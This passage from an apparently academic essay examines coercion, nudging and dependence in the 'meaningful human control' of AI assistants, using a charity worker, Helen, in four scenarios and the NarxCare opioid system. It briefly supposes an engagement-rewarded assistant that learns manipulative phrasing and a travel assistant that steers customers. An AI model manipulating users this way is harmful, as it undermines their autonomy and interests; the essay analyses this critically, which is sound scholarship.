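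Competition between colleagues is harder to describe as coercion, because almost all theorists think that only people can coerce, not circumstances. Kiener reports that some scholars count strong social expectations as coercive, such as a family's expectation that someone will donate a kidney, but the pressure to keep up with colleagues is usually much easier to resist. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) notes that most accounts follow Nozick in treating coercion as pressure on the will through threats. Anderson's own account, as Kiener summarises it, focuses on the use of a large difference in power to restrict what someone can do. That could apply to a large employer or a housing office that closes its front desk, but hardly to a colleague whose reports are better.

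Even real coercion does not always excuse what a person does under it. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to break a woman's window unless she kills another person. The threat wrongs her, but it would not excuse the killing. Similarly, the threat of being fired might partly excuse an employee for using an assistant she distrusts, but not for sending a letter she knows will do serious harm.

Harry Frankfurt went further in a 1973 essay. If a man hands his wallet to a robber because he judges this sensible, we would not blame him, but Frankfurt thinks he has made a choice and is responsible for it. The threat would coerce him in the sense that removes responsibility only if he could not resist it, whatever he thought best.

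This casts doubt on the claim that coercive threats defeat reason-responsiveness. A threat normally gives a person a strong reason to comply, and someone who gives in is responding to that reason. If the employee weighs her wages against her dislike of the assistant and decides to comply, she is in control of that decision, even if she resents having to make it. The claim is more plausible for someone who panics.

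Frankfurt also suggested, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, that a coerced person depends on the coercer for something she needs and that the coercer exploits this. The suggestion fits dependence on an assistant quite well. If a company triples the price for users who can no longer work without its product, it takes nothing that belongs to them, so the increase may not count as a threat on a rights-based account of coercion. The same notes describe a similar case, in which somebody demands an exorbitant payment to rescue a drowning person. If he has no duty to rescue her, his demand is not a threat on such an account, but he still exploits her need, as the company exploits its users' need.

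### The argument for leaving the concept alone

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the only explicit limit their definition of tracking places on whose reasons count is that they must be human. A manager at the travel company could therefore satisfy both conditions, because the assistant steers customers towards the chain as she intends, and she understands how it does so and that they might blame her. As with the commander's deliberate unlawful attack, the steering may be wrong, but it is under human control, and the manager is responsible for it, so there is no responsibility gap. An opponent of the extension can say that this fulfils the theory's purpose.

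However, an assistant rewarded for engagement, like the programs that Burr and colleagues modelled, may find a manipulative phrase by trial and error, and perhaps nobody at the company could have been expected to know. That assistant might fail the tracing condition, while one that the company had carefully designed to manipulate people would pass. This makes sense if we are looking for someone to blame, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know which of the two assistants she can control.

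Opponents can also point out that we already have words for these wrongs. A user who has been steered can complain of manipulation or a loss of autonomy, and an employee under an illegitimate threat can complain of coercion. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt discusses the complaint that a government with wide powers to nudge has "alien control" over its citizens, meaning a power to influence their lives that the citizens do not control. This is a form of domination, and one could make the same complaint about a company. Robbins complained that people already use "meaningful human control" for too many different things, and adding more would make this worse.

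This objection is convincing for the user's own complaints. If an employer wrongly forces someone to use an assistant, it is clearer to say so than to say that she lacks meaningful human control. But the other concepts don't establish whether a user should answer for harm the assistant does to someone else. They also overlap with control more than the objection implies. The remedy for alien control is to give people power over the influence, such as a setting that turns off paid rankings, which would be a form of control over the assistant.

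A company that arranges its users' options may share responsibility for what they choose, even if the users have some control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the captain who makes Jim choose a prisoner the "choice architect", also the usual term for someone who designs nudges. The prisoner's death traces back to the captain even though Jim understands the situation and chooses. Unlike Jim, most users have a good option available, so they should bear more of the responsibility than he does.

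### One user in four situations

Suppose Helen works for a charity and answers letters from families who ask about grants. An assistant drafts her replies. One of its drafts refuses a family a grant because it has overlooked that a child is disabled. Consider four versions of her situation:

- **Free:** Helen tried working with and without the assistant and decided to keep it. She reads every draft and can stop using it when she likes.
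- **Nudged:** One large button sends all the drafts at once, while reading a draft takes several clicks. The maker chose this layout to increase use. Helen now usually presses the button.
- **Dependent:** After three years, Helen has forgotten the grant rules and can't recognise a wrong draft. She wishes this were not so, but relearning the rules would take months.
- **Ordered:** Helen's manager requires everyone to use the assistant. She would rather write her own letters, but she knows the rules, reads every draft and may change or discard it.

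The verdict depends on which condition we apply and how we read it.

| Test | Free | Nudged | Dependent | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, motivating reasons: does it send what she approves? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking, normative reasons: do the letters respond to the families' circumstances? | Mostly | Not if she misses an error by not reading | Not if the draft is wrong | Mostly |
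| Tracing to anyone: does someone understand the system and their responsibility? | Yes | Yes, at least the maker | Yes, if the maker or manager does | Yes |
| Tracing to Helen: does she? | Yes | Yes, if being able to check is enough | Not now | Yes |
| Ownership: is her way of relying on it her own? | Yes | Doubtful | Depends on how it developed | Yes |
| Could she stop using it? | Yes | Yes | Not easily | Not without risking her job |

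If tracking means following Helen's current wishes and tracing can lead to anyone, the assistant can be under meaningful human control in all four versions. These are also the easiest tests for a company to pass. Passing them would reassure a regulator who wanted someone to blame, but it wouldn't show how the four versions differ.

The normative reading does better because it distinguishes the versions in which Helen catches the error from those in which the family gets the wrong letter. But it does so because of the error, not the influence on her. If the assistant never made mistakes, it would pass this test in all four versions, although Helen would be just as nudged or dependent as before.

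Whether the nudged Helen should answer for the letter depends on what she could have known. The condition requires only that she be in a position to understand the assistant, and she could have opened the draft, so she owes the family an answer. But she may reasonably have taken the large button as a sign that the drafts were safe to send. If so, the maker gave her bad advice, as in Levy's account, and shares the responsibility. If she knew why the button was there and pressed it to get home earlier, she is responsible for the habit.

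The dependent Helen resembles the drunk driver if she noticed that she was forgetting the rules and did nothing. Her responsibility then traces back to that time. She is more like the man whose tea somebody drugged if the assistant hid the rules from her from the beginning, so she never had a chance to notice. Just as van den Hoven's pilot should check his cockpit in advance, someone should have asked whether Helen would still be able to check letters after three years. It is reasonable to expect this of a charity, but less so of a private person who has just installed an assistant on her phone.

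In the version where Helen's manager gave the order, she passes every test except the last. If she approves the wrong letter, she can't excuse herself by saying she never wanted the assistant, because she knew the rules and could have corrected the draft. The theory does not say that an employee's reasons must prevail over her manager's, which weakens the objection that the assistant ignores one of Helen's more distal reasons, her wish to do the work herself.

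### Control over the assistant and control over whether to use it

A bus driver controls the bus even though she usually chose neither the bus nor the route, while a passenger doesn't control it even if he got on freely. Helen is like the driver when her manager orders her to use the assistant. She is more like the passenger when she presses the large button without reading anything, although she can take back control at any time.

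Fischer's driver had guidance control even though his faulty steering meant he could only have gone right, which helps explain why an order can leave control intact. If Helen would have used the assistant anyway, the order is like the fault, because it makes no difference to what she does. The comparison is less exact if she uses it only because of the order. The manager then has to answer for the decision to use AI for grant letters, and Helen has less to answer for on that point, but she still has guidance control over what she does with each draft.

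Pressure to adopt an assistant therefore seems to fall outside meaningful human control if it affects only whether a person uses the assistant. It becomes relevant if it also affects what she can do with the results. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. It uses the patient's history of buying medicines, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who knows the drugs were for a dog may disregard the prediction. But the system labels doctors who prescribe more than it advises as overprescribers, and they risk losing their licences or even being prosecuted.

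These doctors are formally allowed to overrule the software, but doing so could end their careers. If a doctor is too afraid to overrule it, the doctor and the software together do not respond to the fact that the painkillers were for a dog. This is a failure of tracking under the ordinary theory, without any extension. The same failure would occur in Helen's case if her manager began to count every correction against her, even if the assistant and the order to use it stayed the same.

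Pressure can also reduce control by taking away time. Suppose Helen used to answer 20 letters in a seven-hour day, or one every 21 minutes. Because the assistant writes quickly, her manager now expects 84, which leaves her five minutes for each. She is still allowed to change any draft, but she no longer has time to check the difficult ones against the family's file. Competition can have the same effect without a manager's order, if a freelance adviser has to keep pace with rivals who send their drafts unread. A charity that wants Helen to remain in control can still require her to use the assistant, but it has to set a quota that leaves her time to read the files.
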